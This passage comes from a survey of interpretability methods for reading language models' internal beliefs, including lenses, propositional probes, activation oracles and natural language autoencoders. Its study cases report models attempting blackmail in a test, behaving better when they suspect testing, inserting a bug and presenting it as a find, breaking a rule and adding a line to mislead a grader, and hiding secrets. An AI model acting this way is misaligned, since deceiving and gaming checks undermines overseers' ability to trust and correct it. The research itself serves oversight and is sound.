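These word directions make up only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into the part that 16 word directions could rebuild and the rest. The first part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the researchers swapped only the first part for that of a different sport, the new sport was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%. The lens therefore seems to pick out the part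 of a representation that matters most for what the model can report.

The method can also uncover a belief that matters for safety. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the team removed the directions for these and related concepts, the model remarked that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Its suspicion thus seems to have been one reason for its good behaviour, though not the main one, since it still refused in most runs.

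Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, but the code is public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model.

### What the lens leaves out

A model can use information that never appears in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. It broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked directly for the length of a line, numbers appeared at many tokens, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

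In a related experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every task but affected only some of them.

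The team also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers. At the highest setting, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step dropped to nearly zero. The model did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice exam questions, but it did worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens mostly shows information the model needs for flexible reasoning but not for many routine tasks.

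This pattern resembles a theory of the human brain in which a "global workspace" makes selected information available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, require two properties of such a workspace, including the ability to select information for "deeper, flexible information processing". A reading of the workspace would therefore leave out whatever the model handles automatically. If belief requires only that a model represent something as true and use it, Sonnet 4.5 believed that its lines were about 46 characters long, and a log based on the lens would have omitted that belief.

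Such a log could also include concepts that don't correspond to beliefs. After the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". These concepts are related to sharks, but the model had no reason to believe that the list contained a whale. The lens has one direction per token, so a word made of several tokens appears only in fragments. In the blackmail test, "blackmail" appeared as "black". The researchers built a version that could recognise 12,700 whole words, but they had to choose the words in advance.

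Another test involved the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text descriptions had mentioned a Russian user before the prompt gave any clue. An automated investigator using the J-lens found nothing specifically Russian until the word "vodka". It had access to only the top 25 tokens at a single layer, so the idea of a Russian user could have been elsewhere, or the text descriptions could have been wrong. The model's switch to Russian didn't depend on the vodka, which makes it somewhat more likely that the lens missed something.

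Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the J-lens, the J++ lens. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight, even though some positions have very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines these with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses a better method to compute derivatives and filters out tokens that keep appearing without good reason. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens, but its output is still a list of separate tokens.

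### The same concepts in a different arrangement

Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy, Anna in Peru". An ideal log of its active concepts would list *Greg*, *Italy*, *Anna* and *Peru*. It would list the same four for "Greg lives in Peru, Anna in Italy", so nobody could tell from the concepts alone who lives where. Working out which concepts belong together is called the binding problem. With ten people and ten countries, one for each person, the same twenty concepts fit 10! (3,628,800) arrangements.

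If the log also recorded the token at which each concept was active, we could guess that concepts active at nearby tokens belonged together. But this wouldn't work for "Greg and Anna live in Italy and Peru respectively", where "Anna" is closer to "Italy" than "Greg" is. It also wouldn't help when several concepts were active at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how the model relates them. They suggest that the model may well organise its concepts in ways the lens doesn't reveal.

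Two of their own transcripts show why this matters, because the lens showed "fake" both when a model noticed a deception and when a model committed one. In the first, Opus 4.5 received invented search results, and the word appeared because the model had apparently recognised them as fake. In the second, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery.

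### From names and countries to propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tackled the binding problem by finding out how a model keeps track of which words go together. They built on an earlier discovery by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt. In a sentence about Greg and Anna, the activation at "Greg" is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the name and one that marks the pair it belongs to:

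activation at "Greg" = vector for Greg + binding vector for the first pair

The activation at "Italy" likewise contains a vector for Italy and a binding vector for the first pair. The activations at "Anna" and "Peru" contain binding vectors for the second pair. If researchers swap the binding vectors of the two names, the model answers as if Greg lived in Peru and Anna in Italy.

To read propositions this way, Feng and colleagues first trained a *name probe* on Tulu-2-13B, a 40-layer language model. For each of 60 names, they averaged the model's activations at that name and subtracted the average over all names, which gave one direction per name. At each token, the probe outputs the name whose direction best matches the activation, or no name if every match is too weak. They made a *country probe* for 16 countries in the same way, along with probes for 41 foods and 14 occupations.

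They then looked for the *binding subspace*, the directions in which the model stores its pairings. They started with a text about two people and moved the binding vectors of both names to their midpoint, then did the same for the countries. The model could no longer tell the pairs apart, so on average it gave the right country a probability of about 0.5 (compared with the wrong one). Next, they pushed the activation of a name in some direction x and that of its country in some direction y, and pushed the other pair the opposite way. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right country after these changes. If x and y match, the model can pair the words again and F goes up. The matrix of second derivatives

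H = ∇x∇yF

measures how well each direction for a name matches each direction for a country. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to capture the pairings. When the researchers exchanged only this part of two names' activations, the model also exchanged their countries, which is good evidence that it uses the binding subspace. It worked even in texts about three people, although they had found the subspace using only two.

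The subspace gives a score for how strongly any two activations belong together:

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

Here z_s and z_t are the activations at tokens s and t, the columns of U are the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths. Suppose the name probe finds Greg and Anna, and the country probe finds Italy and Peru. If the score for Greg and Italy is 300 and the score for Anna and Italy is −100 (both invented), the method pairs Italy with Greg and outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy). It then does the same for Peru.

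### Stories, Spanish and misleading instructions

Each test text described the country, favourite food and occupation of two people, so there were six propositions to find. Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on texts in a fixed template, such as "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan." They had another model rewrite the texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they asked Tulu directly, with questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" They also repeated everything with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the start. The table shows how often each method got all six propositions right without adding a false one.

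| | Template | English story | Spanish story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Asking the model | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Probes, with "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 55% | 24% |
| Asking the model, with "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 4% | 6% |

The researchers also used the Jaccard index, which gives partial credit for partly correct sets. It is the number of propositions in both the true set and the reported set, divided by the number in either. If a method finds five of the six true propositions and adds a false one, its Jaccard index is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes averaged 0.99 on the template, 0.90 on the English stories and 0.78 on the Spanish ones, where asking the model also scored 0.78.

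Much of the decline came from errors in finding the concepts. The food probe identified exactly the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories, compared with 100% of the template texts. If the four probes made mistakes independently, all four would be right on only about 35% of the Spanish stories, even before any pairing. The binding step still mattered a great deal. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the Jaccard index on the template fell to 0.33, the value that results from pairing half the items correctly.

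The misleading instruction barely affected the probes, but it led the model to make at least one mistake about nearly every text. More than half of its individual answers were still right, and its average Jaccard index was about 0.5 in each column, compared with at least 0.76 for the probes. This suggests that the probes aren't just detecting the answer the model is about to give. But this is a fairly easy test of whether they can detect deception, because a model may need to represent the right answer to give the opposite one. In another test, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. It then got every question about these texts wrong, while the probes' Jaccard index fell only from 0.78 to 0.68.

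In a third test, the texts specified the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations. The model sometimes answered with the stereotypical gender even when the text specified the other one. The binding scores showed less of this bias than the answers, but still some. A biased score isn't necessarily an error in the method, since the model may really have paired a nurse, for example, with the wrong gender.

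### Removing the fixed lists

Propositional probes combine directions for individual concepts, so they don't need a separate probe for each proposition. With directions for 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations (131 in total), they can output any of 60 × (16 + 41 + 14) = 4,260 propositions. With 10,000 names and 10,000 things to say about each person, 20,000 directions would cover 100 million propositions. However, someone has to list the concepts in advance. The probes couldn't output that Greg lives in Portugal, because Portugal isn't one of the 16 countries.

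The relations are fixed too. The method reports LivesIn whenever it pairs a person with a country, so it cannot distinguish "Greg lives in Italy" from "Greg has never been to Italy". It also doesn't record the model's attitude toward the proposition. It gives the same result whether a novel or a news report says that Greg lives in Italy, though the model may treat only the report as true.

Real texts can also be more complicated than the ones in these tests. With three people, the binding scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Facts that change are another difficulty. In texts where the contents of boxes keep changing, Llama-3.1-70B did not encode the full current state of the boxes in the activation at the last token (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, 2026). Logging such facts may require combining information from many earlier tokens and working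 out which of it is still current.

One could replace the fixed lists with concepts from a sparse autoencoder or the J-lens, and pair them using the binding subspace. Feng and colleagues don't attempt this, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the structure among concepts to future work. The information a sparse autoencoder loses needn't prevent pairing, because one could compute the binding scores from the original activations. But the scores compare two tokens, and some of the most interesting concepts don't have tokens of their own. When a model infers that Dallas is in Texas, "Texas" may be active at the same token as "Dallas" or "capital". The binding subspace gives only one score for each pair of tokens, so it can't show which of the concepts at a token the score applies to.

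## Training a model to answer questions about activations

Propositional probes can name only the countries on a fixed list. A language model can answer "Where does Greg live?" with any country, so researchers have tried giving one a network's activations and asking it questions about them.

The simplest version, called Patchscopes, uses a second copy of the same network. The researcher gives the copy a prompt such as "The name of the city is", inserts the activation of interest, and lets the copy finish the sentence. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used a similar method to read Gemma's activations. Patchscopes needs no training when the second network is a copy of the first, but the copy was never trained to handle activations inserted into its prompt.

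Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the second copy to answer questions about activations. Their main difficulty was that nobody had a collection of activations with descriptions attached, so they made one by controlling the network's input. For example, another language model writes an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with questions about it, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and their answers. The researchers save the network's activations as it chats with a user under that instruction, then train the second copy to produce the right answers from them. In some examples the activations come only from the conversation that follows the instruction, so the second copy has to infer the instruction from its effects on later tokens. The abstract calls such data "pseudo-labeled", which is a fair description because nobody checked that the activations contained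 each answer.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on more varied data in *Activation Oracles* and tested them on tasks quite unlike the ones they were trained on. They call such a reader an activation oracle and the model it reads the target. The oracle is a copy of the target with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed.

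Suppose a researcher has saved three activations from layer 18 of the target as it read a film review. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then three placeholder tokens (in practice, question marks), then "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researcher's code adds one activation v to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of h and v. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v is scaled down to length 10 before it is added. The oracle therefore receives only the activation's direction, at a strength that doesn't depend on which layer the activation came from. Pan and colleagues had replaced h with v, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacing h made the vectors grow too much during training.

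The training data combined three tasks. The first was LatentQA's questions about instructions. The second turned seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, including "Is this statement true?", which is the same classification a truth probe makes. In the third, the oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them. This third task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples, and it made up about 600,000 of the roughly one million examples. Training took little compute by the standards of the field, with 10 hours on a single H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and the equivalent of 90 hours on a newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B.

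### Secrets that never appear in the text

In the most informative tests, the oracle has to identify something that the target learned in training but never writes. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues gave activations from these versions to an oracle trained only on the original Gemma and asked it a single question. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, versions of Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions in their prompts without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, against 52%. The oracle also beat the earlier internal methods at identifying the gender a model assumed its user to be. However, a method that only prompted the target did better than the oracle on one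 of the three tasks.

An oracle can also describe what changed between two models. The team ran the same harmless prompt through a model before and after extra training, subtracted one set of activations from the other and gave the oracle the difference. An automated investigator then used the oracle's answers to guess what the training had been about. It could tell, for example, that one model had learned to give risky financial advice. The average score was 2 out of 5, which means naming the subject of the training without noticing that anything was wrong with the advice. An existing method that needed tuning for each model scored the same.

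In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three tasks, even though none of those tasks resembled guessing a secret word.

### Answering through a short list of concepts

An activation oracle gives an answer without showing which parts of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a readable step in between. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 active concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768, and a language model called the decoder has to answer questions using only those. If a is the activation, the decoder receives

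a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

The matrix W_enc and the vector b give each concept in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps only the 16 highest scores, and W_emb turns them back into a vector that the decoder can use.

Huang and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder that resemble a sparse autoencoder, but the training rewards useful predictions instead of an accurate copy of the activation. Llama 3.1 8B reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder processes the activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. The decoder was then trained on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. The answers came from Llama's behaviour, because the dataset kept only conversations in which its replies to several questions fitted the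 same assumption. These answers are therefore better labels for a belief than facts about the world would be.

The team also tested very broad questions. They gave Llama disguised requests for dangerous instructions and asked the decoder variants of "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder revealed the harmful action in 50% of its answers, while a LatentQA reader and Llama itself each did so in less than 30%. With the most complicated disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the limit had evidently excluded useful information that was in the activation.

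People can check the decoder's answers against the list of active concepts. Llama's explanations for refusing harmful requests usually mention the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. This is weak support, since the same label also covered full stops and references to future events. The evidence is better for the decoder's answers about Llama's tendency to rank 9.11 above 9.9. About 30% of those answers mentioned times and dates, and date concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had also corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

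### Known answers and unknown ones

Researchers using an oracle don't have to train a probe for each proposition or even list the propositions. Asking the oracle one open question at each token of a thousand-token conversation takes a thousand answers, whereas checking a million statements at each token with a truth probe takes a billion runs. However, each answer will cover only a little of what the model represents.

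The training still needs questions with known answers. Researchers knew the answer "like a pirate" because they had the instructions, and they knew the next 20 tokens because they had the text. Nobody can write the correct answer to "What is the model thinking?" when the thought has left no trace in the text or in behaviour. The method therefore relies on a skill learned from checkable questions carrying over to uncheckable ones, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists among LatentQA's technical challenges. Natural language autoencoders, the subject of the next section, don't need known answers for their main training.

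The same problem arose with Christiano and colleagues' reporter for the diamond vault. An oracle could learn to translate what the target represents, or it could learn to use the activations to reconstruct the text the target was reading and then answer from that text, as any competent reader could. Either approach could do well in training, and predicting nearby tokens directly trains the second.

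### Reading the activation or rebuilding the text

Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how far text alone could explain LatentQA's success. On questions about facts such as the currency of the United States, a LatentQA reader working from Llama 3.1 8B's activations got 64% right, as did ordinary Llama given the original text and no activations. The researchers then trained another model to turn activations back into text and gave Llama only this reconstruction. Llama matched or beat the LatentQA reader on four of the six kinds of question. Success on such questions is therefore not evidence that the reader extracted anything from the activations besides the input text.

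To separate the reader's knowledge from the target's, researchers trained a target on biographies of invented people and gave its activations to an existing LatentQA reader. When the invented facts matched what the people's names suggested, the reader got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts, this fell to 3%, and with invented names and attributes, the reader answered no questions correctly. The researchers also trained the reader on invented people whom the target had never encountered. Between 12% and 45% of the reader's answers, depending on the question, matched facts that only the reader had learned, so a thought log made this way would wrongly attribute some of the reader's beliefs to the target.

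Activation oracles did somewhat better on a similar test with shuffled facts. Given only a sentence containing the person's name, they answered about 14% of open questions correctly on the openly available models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the oracles answered 35% correctly. These scores are low, but the facts may be hard for any method to find. Millicent Li and colleagues got at most about 38% from a linear probe on a related dataset, and usually much less.

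A stricter test keeps the text the same and changes only what came before it. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact. For example, one version might state a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. They collected 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur naturally in the reasoning about either version, and gave the oracle the activations from these phrases. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions about whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. This poor result may be partly due to Qwen3 32B rather than the oracle. Later researchers who adapted the test describe it as one in which the model fails to recognise that a fact is missing. If so, the activations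 may have contained little for the oracle to find.

In another experiment, the team changed an earlier step in Qwen's reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens the oracle received the same. In one example, Qwen originally checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle correctly changed its answer, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the tokens it was reading. All of its correct updates repeated a nearby keyword.

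Oracles evidently extract some information from activations that the text lacks. The secret word in the guessing game never appears in the text, so even a perfect reconstruction of the text would not contain it. Jakkli and colleagues also added a "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations so weakly that its writing hardly changed. The oracle detected the change, but a model that read only the writing did not. A correct answer alone doesn't show that an oracle used such information, since it could have reconstructed the text and answered from that.

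### Vague answers and better training

An answer can also be too general to be wrong. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle about Qwen's reasoning on math, physics and logic problems, a judge model classified 49.4% of 77 answers as vague or generic. More specific answers often contained invented details. For instance, when Qwen was counting ways to arrange plates, the oracle's answer included the letters in "BANANA".

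Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blamed much of this on the training questions. Training on a question whose answer isn't in the activations teaches the oracle to guess or to give vague answers. They made new questions from the target's written reasoning. Another model splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, which should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. The abstract calls these two aims "targetedness" and "solvability".

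They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained it to predict nearby tokens in text that the target had written, and doubled the strength at which the code added the activations. On AObench, a set of tests the team built, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Replacing the LatentQA questions produced the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310.

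Answers became clearly more specific. The score for avoiding invented details fell at first, probably because specific claims give an oracle more chances to be wrong, then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% with the remaining changes. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and say that their oracles frequently invent details. Oracles they trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In an early comparison, a model trained on the full preceding text instead of the activations also performed similarly, though the team considers this result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

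Some earlier failures came from how the oracles were measured. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether the target was flattering its user, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The gap between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case much better, with an AUROC of 0.83. Giving the oracle more tokens also helped. Its explanations of why Qwen was about to backtrack scored 1.26 out of 5 when it saw only the last activation and 2.10 when it saw the last 50. Both findings matter for a running record, since reading one activation at a time would give the oracle the least information.

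### How sure is the oracle?

Researchers could tolerate many wrong answers if they knew which ones to distrust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ways to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. They used the secret-word game because every answer in it is plainly right or wrong. They tested four oracles on 20 words, with 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question, giving 6,000 cases per oracle.

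Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when its answers were wrong. A much better measure of confidence was the share of answers that agreed when the oracle was asked the same question 20 times, with some randomness. For a model hiding the word "blue", an oracle gave a rating of 100 to both a right answer and a wrong one, while the agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

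The table shows results for the oracle on Qwen3.6-27B. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 23% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the answer word | 23% | 0.13 | 0.84 |
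| Agreement over 20 answers | 23% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Scores for the 20 candidate words | 53% | 0.08 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the researchers gave the oracle all 20 possible words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. Accuracy more than doubled, because in free text the oracle often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password" instead. The open question had failed to bring out information that was there. However, comparing probabilities requires a list of possible answers, which open questions were supposed to make unnecessary.

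When nobody can list the possible answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement between repeated attempts, or the probability of the answer, to decide which answers to check first. Keeping only the answers with high agreement can make a record much more accurate, but also much shorter. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the game, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When at least 8 of 10 attempts had to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had an answer, so the filtered record would contain the right word in about 18% of all cases. Agreement is also a weaker guide when an oracle repeats the same mistake, as it might if it were answering from its own knowledge.

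### Learning to ignore a belief

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the model it was going to read made it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each version. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a version with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a version with the same secret.

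A linear probe on the oracle's late activations could still identify the hidden word well above chance, even though the oracle's output ranked it poorly. Switching off the adapter in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than switching it off elsewhere, which suggests that training had changed how the oracle turned information about the word into an answer. The failure was also specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

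Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect in a small model, OLMo 2 1B, that they had trained to favour Italian food (*Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…*). An oracle trained on this model rarely detected the preference, even in models that had acquired it through different kinds of training. An oracle trained on a model obsessed with military submarines detected the food preference about as well as one trained on an ordinary model, but was poor at detecting the submarine obsession.

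They offer a simple explanation. We can roughly divide the activation for a prompt p into two parts:

a(p) = μ + d(p)

The average μ is the same for every prompt, while d(p) changes with the prompt. The correct answers in training depend on the prompt, so an oracle does best by describing d(p) and ignoring μ. If a preference for Italian food is present throughout the oracle's training but is never part of a correct answer, the oracle learns to ignore that too. An oracle trained on the ordinary model hasn't learned to ignore the preference, so it stands out when it appears.

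This is a problem for a thought log, because an oracle would learn to leave out beliefs that affect a model in every conversation. If a model always suspected that it was being tested, an oracle trained on that model might never report the suspicion. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model could help, but only if that version lacked the belief. There may be no such version when a belief develops gradually or during the first stage of training. Fornasiere and colleagues studied models that fully expressed the unwanted behaviour, which they call the worst case. They leave open whether oracles trained on early versions of a model can reliably read later ones.

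## Describing activations in sentences without labels

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this requirement with a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in which one language model turns an activation into English text and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed activation close to the original. Similarly, if one person translates a letter from English into French and another translates it back, we can compare the two English versions without knowing French.

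### From activation to text and back

Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 has read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and we want to know what it represents at the line break. We save its activation h at that point from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the same model with further training, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and we replace that token's usual vector with a rescaled h. The verbalizer then writes a description z, four or five short passages long. The *reconstructor* is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only the description, and a simple learned map turns its last vector into an estimate of h, written R(z).

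The researchers rescale every activation to length 1. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the loss of a reconstructor that outputs h̄ for every description. If that loss is 0.50 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstructor would score 1.

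At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The first stage of training therefore uses example descriptions. To make them, the researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the information a language model would be storing at that point. For a text about Korean history that stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude mentioned that the name "Joseon Dynasty" needed completing. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

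The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. In the version for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each one earns the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖²

Training makes higher-reward descriptions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 on the three Claude models the team studied.

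The reward doesn't require the text to make sense. When the team skipped the first stage in early experiments, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose. Training therefore also applies a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token move away from those it had after the first stage. With β as the weight of the penalty, the verbalizer maximises the average of

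r(h, z) − β · KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after the first stage)

### The supervision that remains

An NLA needs no proposition list, truth labels or questions. Sparse autoencoders and the J-lens don't need them either, but they produce separate concepts, while an NLA produces sentences, which can express who did what. For example, a training task prohibited Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, from using macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's sentences described the line as a trick to mislead a presumed grader, although the model had written nothing like this. An overseer probably wouldn't have prepared a question about that line in advance.

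People still choose the texts, the layer and the tokens to describe. The largest remaining source of supervision is roughly 500,000 summaries written by Claude. Claude receives only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might be thinking, and the verbalizer starts by imitating them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions suggest answers to Claude, which introduces unknown biases.

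Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, measured how much these guesses matter by changing them and retraining an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without giving any information about the activation.

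They then had Claude write summaries that were related to the text but false. After the first stage, an NLA trained on these summaries had an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two had almost the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70. But when another model checked their claims against the text, it judged only 0.7% plausible for the NLA trained on false summaries, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning had reduced the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

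Both NLAs usually got the last word of the text right, which may explain much of their success. Even when Claude was supposed to make everything up, it nearly always quoted the ending correctly. An NLA trained only on the final passage of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. So the machine-written summaries strongly affect whether the sentences are true but hardly affect the reconstruction score.

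### Changing a rabbit to a mouse

If a description captures something the model is using, editing the description should produce a predictable change in what the model does. Opus 4.6 ended the couplet about the carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break, before the model had written any of this, already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

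h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited z) − R(z)

α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

A push towards "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whatever it had been planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions of one token in the formula and added the resulting difference to the activation there. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than with a random push. The edit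 didn't mention any particular number, so it probably changed something the model was using to choose its answer. However, the result depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the push may act like a new instruction in the prompt, and that the state it changes could be a representation of the task or a tendency towards certain outputs. Under the definition used here, a representation of the task would count as a belief if the model treated it as true. The objection still matters because the push might have worked even if the original description had been wrong. The support for that description comes from the model's behaviour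 before the edit, when it kept choosing even numbers.

In another case, a separate method confirmed the NLA's description. The team gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's description, the model had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that answer. The team then traced which features affected the output, as Lindsey and colleagues had done for Dallas, and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model called the calculator and outweighed the calculator's result.

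The team also tracked five tests during training in which they knew from the setup what an activation should contain. Scores generally improved, but some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% accuracy on classification questions. A model that only read the original text would do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that an NLA finds anything that isn't in the text.

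*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post, suggests one reason why a large rise in FVE may bring only a small gain. Its author trained an NLA on Qwen 3.6-27B and measured separately how well it rebuilt the small part of each activation that the J-lens can read. The NLA rebuilt that part nearly as well at the start of reinforcement learning as at the end, and about 95% of the improvement was in the rest of the activation. If the J-lens finds most of what a model uses for flexible reasoning, a rise in FVE mostly reflects better reconstruction of other information.

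### Suspicion of being tested

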